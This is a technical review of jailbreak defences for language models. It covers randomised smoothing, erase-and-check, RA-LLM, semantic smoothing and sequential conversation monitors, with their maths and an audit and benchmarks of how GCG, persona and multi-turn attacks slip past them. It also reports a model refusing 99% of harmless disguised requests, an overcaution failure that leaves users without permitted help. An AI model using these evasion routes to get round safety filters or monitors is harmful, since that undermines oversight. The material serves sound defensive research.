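The system alters the whole prompt because a defender can't tell where an attack string begins, or whether there is one. The judge can be another model, but for the GCG tests Robey and colleagues used a list of refusal phrases, so the vote was between refusing and complying. When the alterations were heavy, the target often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. This reply matched no phrase on the list, so it counted as a jailbreak. With four copies or fewer, changing 20% of the characters sometimes gave a higher measured attack success rate than changing less.

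GCG strings are brittle, probably because of how the search finds them. The search scores only the exact string, so it doesn't favour strings that would survive a typing error. Changing one character can also alter how the model splits the surrounding text into tokens, which may replace several tokens the search chose. Ordinary language has more redundancy, so a model can usually still interpret the question when someone asks how to "bo1l an egg".

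Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests with Vicuna and 51% with Llama 2. SmoothLLM cut both rates to below 1% when it used swaps and more than six copies. With only two copies and 10% of the characters swapped, the rates were 13.9% for Vicuna and 3.1% for Llama 2.

With two copies, the attack succeeds only if both answers are jailbreaks, so on Vicuna a single altered copy must have failed to stop the attack at least 13.9% of the time. This seems inconsistent with the finding, mentioned earlier, that changing a tenth of a string's characters can cut success below 1%. However, an appendix describes running the full defence for that measurement, so the figure below 1% may already include a vote.

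### The arithmetic of the vote

To work out how N and q affect the result, Robey and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that the attack string is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if k or more of the string's characters are changed and works if fewer are.

Suppose that the prompt has m characters, of which the last s are the attack string, and that the defence swaps M = qm of them, rounded down. The chance α that one altered copy breaks the attack is the chance that at least k of the changes land in the string. If every replacement differs from the character it replaces, this is

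$$\alpha = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,\,s)} \frac{\binom{s}{i}\binom{m-s}{M-i}}{\binom{m}{M}}$$

The fraction is the chance that exactly i of the M positions fall inside the string. In SmoothLLM a replacement can happen to match the original character, because the system draws it at random from an alphabet of v characters. To allow for that, each term needs the further factor

$$\sum_{j=k}^{i}\binom{i}{j}\,\frac{(v-1)^{j}}{v^{i}}$$

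which is the chance that at least k of the i replacements are real changes. Anyone implementing this from the original paper should know that its formula for α has a misprint, with M where the first binomial coefficient should have the length of the attack string.

The defence succeeds if at least half of the copies break the attack. The copies are independent, so the chance of this is the same as that of getting enough heads from N tosses of a biased coin:

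$$\text{success} = \sum_{r=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{r}\,\alpha^{r}(1-\alpha)^{N-r}$$

Suppose a 100-character prompt ends in a 20-character attack string, and the defence changes 10% of the characters. If k = 2, the attack still works on a copy only when at most one of the ten changes falls in the string. The chance of no hits is 0.095 and the chance of one is 0.268, so α, the chance that the attack fails on a copy, is about 0.637. (With a 100-character alphabet, α is 0.63. The misprinted formula gives about 0.10.) A vote across ten copies then stops the attack about 89% of the time.

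Voting helps here because a single altered copy of the prompt is more likely than not to stop the attack. If that probability, α, were 0.2, a vote among ten copies would stop the attack only about 3% of the time, compared with 20% for one altered copy without a vote.

| Chance α that one copy breaks the attack | Vote of 2 | Vote of 10 | Vote of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 0.4 | 64% | 37% | 24% |
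| 0.5 | 75% | 62% | 59% |
| 0.637 | 87% | 89% | 93% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 99% | 99.9% |

When α is below one half, every extra pair of copies makes the defence worse, because the majority more reliably reflects what a typical copy does. The results for two copies look good because the tie rule lets a single refusal decide the vote. Adding a third copy to make the number odd would raise the requirement to two refusals, and at α = 0.637 the defence's success rate would drop to 70% despite the extra computation.

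The result is also very sensitive to k. In the same example, if the string survives two changes (k = 3), α falls to 0.32 and a vote of ten succeeds 18% of the time. With k = 4, the vote succeeds about 0.2% of the time. Real GCG prompts are easier to defend against than this example because the attack string is a larger part of them. In the attacks on Llama 2, the string averaged about 95 of 168 characters, so altering a tenth of the prompt changes about nine characters in the string, and α is still near 0.8 for k = 8.

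A defender facing a sturdier string can raise q. In the 100-character example, changing 30% of the characters instead of 10% would raise α for k = 4 to 0.92. But heavy changes also damage ordinary requests. Llama 2 normally scores 76.7% on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks. With 20 copies and patches covering just 5% of each prompt, it scored 70.3%, and with swaps, 64.3%.

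Part of that loss comes from step 6, which gives the user an answer to a damaged prompt. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the altered copies only to decide whether to accept the request. If the request is accepted, the user gets an answer to the original prompt. Robey and colleagues describe a similar variant, but their description returns the answer to the original prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak. If the altered copies had defeated an attack, that answer would be the jailbroken one. The variant performed well in tests, so the description is probably wrong and the code right.

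### When some strings survive the changes

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attack strings really are k-unstable. They used GCG and PAIR to attack 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, then changed more and more characters. Attack success did not drop suddenly to zero at some k. It decayed roughly exponentially, and for GCG on Llama 2 with swapped characters it followed

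$$ASR(k) \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

They therefore replace k-instability with a weaker condition. A string is (k, ε)-unstable if, once k or more of its characters have changed, the attack still works with probability at most ε. The new lower bound on α is the earlier sum multiplied by 1 − ε, and the formula for the vote stays the same. Setting ε to zero gives the original certificate.

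Kumarappan and Mehrotra give the example of an organisation that wants a 95% chance of stopping a GCG attack on Llama 2 and accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve falls below 0.05 at k = 5.5, so the organisation uses k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character attack string and q = 10%, they say that ten copies are typically enough. Their formula gives α of at least 0.93, and at 0.93 the defence already succeeds 99.5% of the time with two copies.

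That is suspiciously good, probably because ε is an average over many attack strings, whereas the formula treats it as a property of each one. Suppose that one string in twenty survives every alteration and the rest always fail. The average survival rate is 5%, so according to the formula a vote of ten almost always stops the attack. But the attack would succeed 5% of the time however many copies vote, and an attacker who finds one of the surviving strings can keep using it. The curve's constant term, 0.013, would fit a small group of such strings, although it could also come from mistakes by the judge. Before relying on the vote, an operator should measure survival separately for each string, using many altered copies of each.

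Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence, and note that their curves may not hold for other models or attacks.

Lin and colleagues avoid assumptions about the string altogether. Their theorem, which covers any defence that alters copies and takes a majority vote, takes α as given. It guarantees success with probability at least 1 − ε if

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}}$$

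Here ε is the failure rate that the operator will accept for the whole vote. By the bound, 95% success requires an α of at least 0.89 with ten copies and 0.62 with a hundred. The paper calls the bound tight, but the exact sum shows that an α of about 0.70 is enough with ten copies. More usefully, the theorem shows that the required α never falls below one half, so adding copies can't make the vote reliable if the alteration usually leaves the jailbreak working. The theorem doesn't show how to find α for an attack that the defender hasn't seen, which is the hard part.

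### Erase-and-check

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) get a stronger guarantee by replacing the majority vote with a stricter rule. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels text as harmful or not. In its simplest form, the method runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt with its last token erased, then with its last two erased, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the system blocks the prompt.

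The proof is short. Let P be a harmful request and S a string that an attacker adds to the end, with no more than d tokens. One of the erased versions removes exactly S and leaves exactly P. If the filter flags P on its own, it will flag that version, and the system will block the prompt. Write h(P) = 1 if the filter flags P, and EC(P + S) = 1 if erase-and-check blocks the attacked prompt. Averaged over any set of harmful requests,

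$$\mathbb{E}\left[EC(P+S)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[h(P)\right] \quad \text{whenever } |S| \le d$$

The theorem holds whether or not S is fragile and however the attacker found it. A defender can calculate the guarantee without running any attack, by testing the filter on plain harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues found that Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 such requests, and that DistilBERT, a much smaller model they fine-tuned for the task, flagged 100% of 120. These percentages are the "certified accuracies" quoted for the method. Because 120 requests is a small sample, DistilBERT's true rate could plausibly be as low as 97.5%.

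Certified accuracy measures only how often the system detects harmful requests that still appear word for word in the prompt, with at most d tokens added in places the system checks. If someone rewrites a request to forge a prescription as a story about a pharmacist, P has changed and the theorem no longer applies. Pratap and colleagues find that persona jailbreaks fall outside the theorem for the same reason, however much of the prompt the system erases. The certificate also doesn't cover harmless prompts, so only testing can show how many of those the system blocks.

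A majority vote over the same erased versions would certify much less. Only one version is sure to equal P, and those with fewer tokens erased still contain part of the attack string, which might fool the filter. Kumar and colleagues prove that a vote could certify attack strings of at most d/2 tokens. They can use the stricter rule because the guarantee only has to cover harmful requests disguised as harmless ones. Nobody gains much by disguising a harmless request as a harmful one.

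Every extra check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt. Erasing the end of a question can also make it look worse, as when "How can I kill a process that has frozen?" becomes "How can I kill". To reduce this problem, Kumar and colleagues included shortened harmless prompts in DistilBERT's training data. When they erased up to 20 tokens from the end, the Llama 2 version let through 97% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version 98%. However, ChatGPT wrote those prompts. They average about 15 tokens and ask for things like a description of Marie Curie's life, while real traffic contains many prompts that are harder to classify.

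The number of checks depends on where the attacker may put the added tokens. The last column of the table is for a 16-token request, about the average length in Kumar and colleagues' set of harmful requests, with 20 added tokens and d = 20.

| Where the added tokens may be | Growth in checks for a prompt of n tokens | Checks in the example |
|---|---|---|
| All at the end | d | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | nd | 531 |
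| Scattered anywhere | n^d | About 55 billion |

If the attacker may use b separate blocks, the number of checks grows as (nd)^b. Certifying against scattered tokens is practical only for very short attacks. With DistilBERT on a fast graphics processor, allowing for six scattered tokens took an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

Kumar and colleagues also tried shortcuts that give up the certificate. When they attacked the DistilBERT filter directly with a version of GCG, 20 added tokens made it miss every harmful prompt. Checking a random 30% of the erased versions brought detection back above 90%. That sample would include the plain request only about 30% of the time, so removing most of an attack string must often be enough. A greedy variant repeatedly erases whichever token most raises the filter's harm score. After nine rounds, it caught over 94% of the attacks and wrongly flagged fewer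 than 4% of harmless prompts. A third shortcut, which used the filter's gradients to choose the tokens to erase, caught 76%.

### Dropping tokens and counting refusals

*Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes RA-LLM, which uses the target's own refusals instead of the filter that erase-and-check needs. RA-LLM first lets the target answer the full prompt. If the target refuses, the process ends there. Otherwise, RA-LLM makes 20 copies of the prompt, drops a random 30% of the tokens from each, and has the target generate about the first ten tokens of an answer to each copy, because a refusal normally shows in the opening words. If more than 20% of the copies get a refusal, RA-LLM rejects the request. If not, the user receives the answer to the full prompt, so the dropped tokens don't affect its quality.

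The low threshold is the main difference from SmoothLLM. Suppose each altered copy of a jailbreak has a 30% chance of getting a refusal. A majority vote over 20 copies would stop the attack about 5% of the time, while RA-LLM, which needs only five refusals, would stop it 76% of the time. The low threshold also makes accidental refusals more likely to block a harmless request. Cao and colleagues give the example of "Do you like apples?" losing its verb, after which the target may reply that it can't answer. If each copy of a harmless request has a 5% chance of being refused this way, RA-LLM wrongly rejects the request about 0.3% of the time. At 10% per copy, it does so about 4% of the time.

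In the tests, RA-LLM cut the success rate of GCG strings made for each request from 98.7% to 10.7% on Vicuna and from 96.0% to 6.7% on Guanaco, another open model. It also reduced the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 from 82% to 8%. With RA-LLM, Vicuna still answered 98.7% of harmless requests, down from 99.3%, and Guanaco answered 92.0%, down from 95.3%.

RA-LLM also has a theorem, but it can't explain these results. The theorem relies on copies in which random dropping removes every token of the attack, which is possible only if the system drops at least as many tokens as the attack contains. At a 30% dropping rate, the system can remove all of a 20-token attack string only if the request itself has at least 47 tokens. The longest request in the harmful set that Kumar and colleagues measured has 33.

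Longer requests wouldn't help much. The theorem also requires that, when blank padding replaces the attack, the target's refusal rate exceeds the 20% threshold plus the chance that at least one attack token survives. With 20 attack tokens, at least one almost always survives, so the refusal rate would have to exceed 120%. Even with two, it would have to exceed 110%. At its default settings, RA-LLM therefore has a guarantee only against single-token attacks. Its success against GCG must come from copies in which part of the string remains but no longer works. SmoothLLM depends on the same brittleness.

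### Changing the wording but keeping the meaning

Random typing errors and missing words are unlike most of a model's training text, so its response to them is hard to predict. Other defences try to produce altered prompts that still read normally.

In paraphrasing, a second model rewrites the prompt in different words, which is meant to preserve the request. An attack string that reads as gibberish has no meaning to preserve, so it should disappear or change too much to work. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the rewriter, using a single rewritten prompt and no vote, and GCG's success rate on Guanaco fell from 96% to 33%. The rewriter could produce at most 100 tokens, which is enough for a one-line request but would lose most of a pasted document. Because rewriting can make answers worse, the paper suggests it as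 the second defence for flagged prompts, mentioned earlier, so that a user whose prompt is wrongly flagged gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none.

Retokenisation splits the prompt into different tokens without changing its characters. A tokeniser normally builds common words by merging smaller pieces, and this defence randomly skips some of the merges, so "prescription" might reach the model as four fragments instead of one or two tokens. The model can usually still read the word, but it no longer receives the particular tokens that GCG selected. The defender needs control of the tokeniser, which a customer who can only send text to a closed model doesn't have.

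Semantic smoothing changes several copies of a prompt in ways that preserve its meaning, then takes a vote. The changes include correcting spelling, altering verb tenses, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, a small trained network can choose which change suits each prompt, since a summary might ruin a precise instruction that a synonym would leave intact. The paper also finds that these changes help explain how GCG's nonsense strings work, by turning them into text a person can interpret.

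SmoothLLM's certificate doesn't extend to this method, because it depends on counting the positions at which two strings of equal length differ, which can't be done for a prompt and its summary. Lin and colleagues' theorem applies only if α, the chance that a paraphrase breaks the jailbreak, is known, and that chance is hard to predict. If the harmful purpose and the disguise are both part of the prompt's meaning, a faithful paraphrase will preserve both.

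Self-denoised smoothing, introduced in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising (2023)*, hides random words in copies of the input, has the same model fill the gaps, and then has it process the repaired copies before a vote. Earlier researchers had to train a model to cope with missing words, but self-denoising uses the model's existing ability to guess them. The aim is to leave enough context for the model to recover the request, but not an attack string, whose missing parts are nearly impossible to guess. The method's robustness certificate is for classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing (2024)* extends the tests to jailbreaks, with noise levels from 5% to 30%, and reports that all three smoothing methods it compared made the models more resistant.

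Lin and colleagues' own defence also damages the prompt and then repairs it. It changes random characters or words, then applies one of the semantic operations above. They argue that the repair doesn't simply undo the damage, because the damage is local while the repair rewrites the prompt according to its overall meaning. They also argue that the rewriting adds further changes, so the defence can reach any given k with less random damage. This is plausible for a GCG string, which the repair step can't reconstruct. For a fluent jailbreak, a spelling correction might restore the exact words that the damage removed, which would reduce the number of changes.

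### Certificates that limit the attacker's edits

SmoothLLM's certificate depends on the attack being fragile. Classical randomised smoothing doesn't need that assumption to guarantee the outcome for every change to the prompt within a set limit, including changes nobody has tried.

To calculate such a guarantee, a defender measures how the model behaves on altered copies of the original prompt, then works out the worst behaviour on the attacked prompt consistent with those measurements. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models (2025)* shows that this is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit. Each possible altered text is an item, its weight is the chance that it arises from the original prompt, and its value to the attacker is the chance that it arises from the attacked one. In the worst case, the model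 makes its mistakes on texts that the attack makes much more likely. If the two prompts share many of their altered copies, the attack can do little to make mistakes more likely, so the guarantee is strong.

A defence mustn't disturb some parts of a chat system, such as the operator's system prompt and the markers that separate the speakers' text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment (2026)* keeps these fixed and randomly removes tokens only from the user's message, which an attacker controls. Its certificate gives the number of token edits that the defence can withstand.

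How much text to delete depends on the length of the input. Deleting most of a long review may leave its opinion clear, but deleting the same share of a ten-word message could remove everything that matters. *AdaptDel (2025)* adjusts the deletion rate to input length and obtains stronger certificates than fixed-rate methods, especially for long texts. It deals with text classifiers, not jailbreaks, but chat services also receive prompts of very different lengths.

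Most smoothing certificates cover small changes to a prompt, which makes them a poor fit for jailbreaks. Kumar and colleagues point out that an attack string can be longer than the request itself. Removing enough text to cover a 20-token attack on a 16-token request would leave very little of the request. Removing more text also eventually deletes the words that made the request harmful. If "forge" disappears from a request to forge a prescription, even a perfect judge has no reason to refuse what is left, and the vote will count that copy as safe to answer.

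## Checking whether an input defence's assumptions hold

The defences in the last section work only against attacks that meet certain conditions. Before relying on a defence, an operator can check whether the attacks it expects meet them. In 2026, Pratap and colleagues ran this check on six defences that inspect or alter the user's input, using jailbreaks written in ordinary language. Their procedure is worth copying, but they draw more conclusions than their results support.

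### The procedure and the test

The procedure has four steps.

1. Write down the condition the defence needs. If the defence has a theorem, the theorem states the condition. Otherwise, work it out from the inventors' explanation of why the defence should work.
2. Ask whether the expected attack can meet that condition.
3. If it can't, predict what the results should look like, before seeing any data.
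4. Run the attacks and compare the results with the prediction.

SmoothLLM assumes that an attack fails once a few characters change. A persona jailbreak still makes sense with some typing errors, so this assumption probably doesn't hold for it. Each altered copy should then work about as well as the original, and after the vote the attack should succeed about as often as it would without the defence, or more often, however many copies are used.

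Pratap and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters on a local workstation with default settings. They took 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit and GitHub, and added some of their own. They did not adapt any of the prompts to a particular defence. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers, and people checked a subset of its labels. The study produced 13,800 records, 6,000 of them from a separate test of multi-turn conversations. The table shows the attack success rates for single prompts.

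| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | 62.5% | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 32% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
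| Mean | 13.33% | 15.17% | 13.16% | 10.66% | 16.00% | 11.53% |

No defence changed the mean success rate by more than 2.67 percentage points, and the success rate rose in 11 of the 30 model-defence pairings.

### Which condition broke in each defence

SmoothLLM's results fit the prediction. With ten copies and 10% of the characters swapped, the rate on Granite fell by an amount that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.32), and the rates on Phi-4 and DeepSeek rose. But these figures don't test the condition directly, because they don't show how often a single altered copy still works. Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured this. For GCG strings for Llama 2 with a run of ten characters changed, their fitted curve still gave a success rate of about 10%.

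Fluent attacks don't always survive such changes, either. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* reports a test in which PAIR attacked Vicuna through each defence. Vicuna refused 28% of the attacks with no defence, 54% with SmoothLLM changing 10% of the characters, and 68% with self-denoised smoothing hiding 30% of the words. Since Pratap and colleagues don't count PAIR as semantic, their audit leaves out a fluent attack that these defences partly stopped.

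Erase-and-check works only if erasing a limited number of tokens leaves the plain harmful request, which doesn't happen with a persona jailbreak. As predicted, the success rate was 13.16% whether the system erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. In every record, the erased versions were either all safe or all unsafe.

Some of these figures are hard to reconcile with the design by Kumar and colleagues, which blocks a prompt if the filter flags even one version. In the audit, every version was labelled unsafe in 283 records, yet 91 of those count as successful jailbreaks that the defence missed. Blocking those 91 would have lowered the overall success rate to 8.1%. Either the audit's implementation didn't block what it flagged, or "unsafe" didn't mean that the filter had flagged the version. The researchers may also have collected the target's answers once and reused them, which would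 explain why the rates are identical at all three depths.

The condition can also fail just because a disguise is long. Suppose a template puts a fixed story before a plain 20-token request, making a prompt of 396 tokens, about the average length in the audit. The version of the theorem that allows one added block anywhere would cover this prompt, but the system would have to run the filter about 78,000 times.

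Self-denoised smoothing works only if the model fills the gaps in a prompt without restoring the attack. Pratap and colleagues hid 30% of the tokens and expected the model to rebuild the jailbreak, because the visible 70% of a role-play story largely determines the rest. The attack's success rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 36%, which could be chance (p ≈ 0.06). But on Granite it fell from 56% to 28%, the largest change in the single-prompt tests and the least likely to be chance (p < 0.001). They suggest that hiding words sometimes removed enough of the role-play to weaken the attack. If so, the defence partly worked as intended, and the prediction failed on one of the only two models that could test it properly.

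For semantic smoothing, the audit predicted that faithful rewrites would preserve the attack, and the success rate did rise on both vulnerable models. But *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* sets a less demanding condition, that a rewrite remove the disguise while keeping the request. A summary may do this by leaving out a fictional setting, though it may remove only some of the disguise. In the paper's example, the summary drops part of the setting and keeps the fictional role. The condition might hold for summaries and fail for spelling corrections, but the audit's results are for the whole vote and don't separate the two.

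The perplexity filter assumes that attacks look unusual, and this is the most clearly broken assumption. Pratap and colleagues report that the filter flagged none of 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. This fits Alon and Kamfonas's earlier finding on hand-written jailbreaks. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* reproduced that finding, with most scores between 20 and 60.

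### Monitors that follow a conversation

An attacker can also split a harmful request into several messages that each look harmless. Someone who wants to forge a prescription might ask separately about its layout, wording and printing. A sequential monitor checks the conversation after every turn and decides whether to stop it.

Pratap and colleagues built theirs on CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", a rule from the 1950s for detecting when a process changes. The monitor keeps a running total of the evidence:

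$$G_i = \max(0,\; G_{i-1} + \ell_i)$$

Here ℓ_i is the logarithm of how many times more likely turn i's score is in a harmful conversation than in a harmless one. A suspicious turn raises the total G and an innocent turn lowers it. The monitor stops the conversation when G reaches a threshold. Because G can't go below zero, an attacker can't use a long, innocent opening to offset later suspicious turns.

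In the limit where false alarms are very rare, it is mathematically guaranteed that no other rule with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. The guarantee requires ℓ to average below zero in harmless conversations and above zero once an attack begins. Even then, because it is a result about a limit, it has little bearing on the audit's conversations, which had only four turns.

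*SafeDream* (2026) uses a similar rule. It converts each turn's risk score r to its log-odds, log(r/(1−r)), and subtracts the average for harmless conversations. Suppose harmless turns typically score 0.05 and each attack turn scores 0.10. Each attack turn then adds about 0.75 to the total, and four turns add about 3. The monitor can catch an attack in which no single turn looks alarming, but only if its turns consistently score a little higher than harmless ones.

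In the audit, the attacks succeeded in 2,526 of the 6,000 conversations, or 42.1%. The monitor raised an alarm in only 306 of those, about 12%. It also raised 523 alarms in the other 3,474 conversations, about 15%. Pratap and colleagues' explanation is that each turn looked polite and harmless, so the total never built up.

The audit counts the 523 alarms as false, but the conversations without a jailbreak appear to be failed attacks, not harmless chats. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that some datasets label attempted jailbreaks as positive and others only successful ones. If attempts count as positive, the monitor caught 829 of 6,000 attacks, or 13.8%, and the audit has no measure of false alarms. Some of the 523 may be attacks that the monitor stopped in time. A fairer test would include harmless conversations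 of the same length. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compares risky conversations with "benign twins" that have the same number of user turns.

The catch rate is low under either definition, but it may not apply to other monitors. A keyword list scored the turns in half of the records and a language model scored them in the other half, and the audit combines the results. The explanation for the failure also suggests that the monitor scored each turn separately, while the published monitor that inspired it reads the whole conversation so far. The published monitor stopped 93% of attacks on its own benchmark, although Pratap and colleagues think those attacks were easier to spot.

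The multi-turn test was also never run without the monitor, so the 42.1% doesn't show whether the monitor helped. The results do show that single prompts can be a poor guide to conversations. DeepSeek refused all 100 single prompts but gave in during 75.7% of the conversations, while OLMo gave in during 5%.

### How much of the audit's result is noise

Four of the six models refused every prompt even without a defence, so their attack success rates could only stay at zero or rise. These models account for seven of the 11 rises. In the ten pairings of a defence with one of the other two models, Granite and Phi-4, the rate rose in four and fell in six, so the audit doesn't show that defences tend to raise the rate.

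Some of the rises can't be due to the defence. A perplexity filter either blocks a prompt or passes it on unchanged, so it can't cause a jailbreak. Yet the rate with the filter rose from 0% to 5% on Gemma and from 0% to 1.2% on DeepSeek. Erase-and-check, as its inventors describe it, also either blocks a prompt or passes it on, but DeepSeek's rate with it was 11%. These two defences account for five of the 11 rises. Unless the audit's versions worked differently, something else changed between the runs.

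Phi-4's result with the perplexity filter raises the same problem. If the filter flagged nothing, Phi-4 received the same prompts as in the undefended test, so the attack success rate should have been about the same. It was 11% with the filter and 24% without it. The audit's totals are consistent with 500 runs per model with the filter, or five for each prompt. Even if those count as only 100 runs, one per prompt, the difference is statistically significant by the test that Pratap and colleagues use (p ≈ 0.02).

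The filter may have had an effect even though its perplexity detector never fired, because a "token-ratio heuristic" filtered 803 records, about 27%. If the system blocked those prompts, the figure of zero detections is misleading. Blocking them could explain why the rate fell on Phi-4, but not why it rose on Gemma.

Random variation probably explains part of the gap. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful requests, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random the output is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts across runs. Even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most likely next token, 5% to 12% did. Part of that variation came from the judge, which sometimes labelled identical answers differently.

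However, changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in an overall rate. If Phi-4's true rate on these prompts were 24%, two runs would typically differ by no more than about 6 points through random variation. A gap of 13 points therefore makes a difference in the settings, the judge or the software a serious possibility.

This makes it hard to attribute the rise on Phi-4 from 24% to 38% to SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues propose that the random characters disrupt the surface features that the model's refusals depend on, which pushes a borderline model into answering. This is plausible, and if it is right, changing more characters should produce a larger rise, but they did not test this. The rise is the largest of 30 comparisons, and its p-value of about 0.03 is not adjusted for that number. It is also about the same size as the unexplained fall with the perplexity filter.

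The vote could account for some of the rise. If Phi-4 answers a certain jailbreak prompt 75% of the time, a majority vote over ten unaltered copies would let it through 92% of the time. In the worst case, voting alone could raise a true rate of 24% to almost 30%. Separating these causes would take repeated undefended runs and a vote over unaltered copies. The audit doesn't establish that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe, though it may have.

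### Checks to run before deployment

Pratap and colleagues recommend writing down the defence's assumption, doing the arithmetic before running any tests, checking whether the defence does harm as well as whether it protects, and trying at least one multi-turn attack. Given the problems above, several other steps seem worth adding.

1. **State what result would count against the prediction.** "The outcome will follow the model's own behaviour" fits almost any result. "At least 90% of altered copies will still work" can fail.
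2. **Check that the guarantee is achievable.** If all N altered copies of a prompt get safe answers, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the chance that another copy would is $(0.025)^{1/N}$. This is 0.48 for five copies and 0.54 for six, so a certificate that needs a clear majority is impossible with five copies, even if they all agree.
3. **Include an attack that the defence should stop.** The audit had no GCG strings. If erase-and-check had let those through as well, the fault would probably have been in the implementation.
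4. **Repeat the undefended test.** In Larsen's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a single run at temperature 0 matched the majority verdict of five runs for 98.7% of requests. At temperature 1, the figure was 90.3%. The number of prompts matters too. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 24% to 38%, an operator needs about 170 prompts in each condition, and for a rise from 24% to 29%, about 1,200.
5. **Put harmless requests in the same disguise.** Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets and added a template that explained the encoding. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of harmful requests in this form, but also 99% of harmless ones. With the template alone and no changed letters, it still refused 83% of the harmless requests, compared with 10% when they were in plain text.
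6. **Test the judge on harmless answers.** In the same study, Zhang and colleagues found that their yes-or-no jailbreak judge flagged 61% to 70% of replies to ordinary harmless requests. Llama Guard 3, which the audit used, may have the opposite problem, given how many jailbroken answers it missed in the Shang and Wei test.
7. **Test conversations separately.** Run the same multi-turn attacks with and without the monitor, and include harmless conversations of equal length.

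If the condition a defence relies on fails, its guarantee no longer applies, but the defence may still help, as self-denoised smoothing seems to have done on Granite. A successful test shows only that the condition held for the prompts tested. Public prompts can't show what an attacker would write after studying the defence, and because they have circulated widely, some models may already have learned to refuse them.

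## Measuring the three families on the same attacks and counting their costs

Most of the success rates so far come from papers that tested one defence with their own attacks, target models and judges. A fair comparison has to run every defence against the same attacks. Xu and colleagues did this in 2024 with nine attacks and seven defences. Four later comparisons support parts of their ranking and contradict other parts.

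### The 2024 baseline

Xu and colleagues tested nine attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. They used 60 harmful questions, ten in each of six categories. Two of the attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, require access to the model's internals, so they ran only the other seven on GPT-3.5. PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzz use language models to write or vary prompts. Three others use fixed templates: a collection of 78 templates, a set from Wei and colleagues' *Jailbroken*, and DeepInception, which nests stories inside each other. The ninth, "Parameters", leaves the question unchanged and varies sampling settings such as temperature.

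The researchers kept every prompt that had jailbroken an undefended model and ran it through each defence. SmoothLLM and RA-LLM used input permutation. The other five were auxiliary checkers: Bergeron, a perplexity filter, OpenAI's moderation service, and two open-source tools, LLM Guard and Aegis. The researchers also tested each defence on 805 harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test of answer quality.

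The table shows defence passing rates on Vicuna, the share of working jailbreaks that each defence missed. It omits Aegis, which let through only six of the 805 harmless prompts.

| Attack (working prompts) | SmoothLLM | RA-LLM | Perplexity filter | Bergeron | LLM Guard | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (124) | 15.3% | 9.7% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 99.2% | 88.7% |
| Parameters (3,050) | 18.5% | 10.0% | 95.9% | 7.6% | 98.9% | 90.6% |
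| TAP (461) | 65.9% | 23.4% | 96.7% | 32.1% | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| PAIR (402) | 70.9% | 23.4% | 96.5% | 32.6% | 99.0% | 96.5% |
| 78 templates (13,161) | 67.7% | 41.8% | 13.2% | 32.0% | 12.4% | 83.2% |
| Jailbroken (2,104) | 74.1% | 56.3% | 62.9% | 31.1% | 39.9% | 88.0% |
| GPTFuzz (325) | 77.2% | 53.8% | 1.5% | 41.5% | 21.2% | 78.2% |
| AutoDAN (252) | 97.2% | 60.7% | 3.2% | 48.8% | 3.6% | 95.6% |
| DeepInception (30) | 100% | 86.7% | 0% | 30.0% | 100% | 100% |
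| **Average of the nine attacks** | 65.2% | 40.6% | 41.5% | 29.1% | 63.5% | 89.9% |
| **Harmless prompts let through** | 89.1% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 98.1% | 99.1% | 99.8% |

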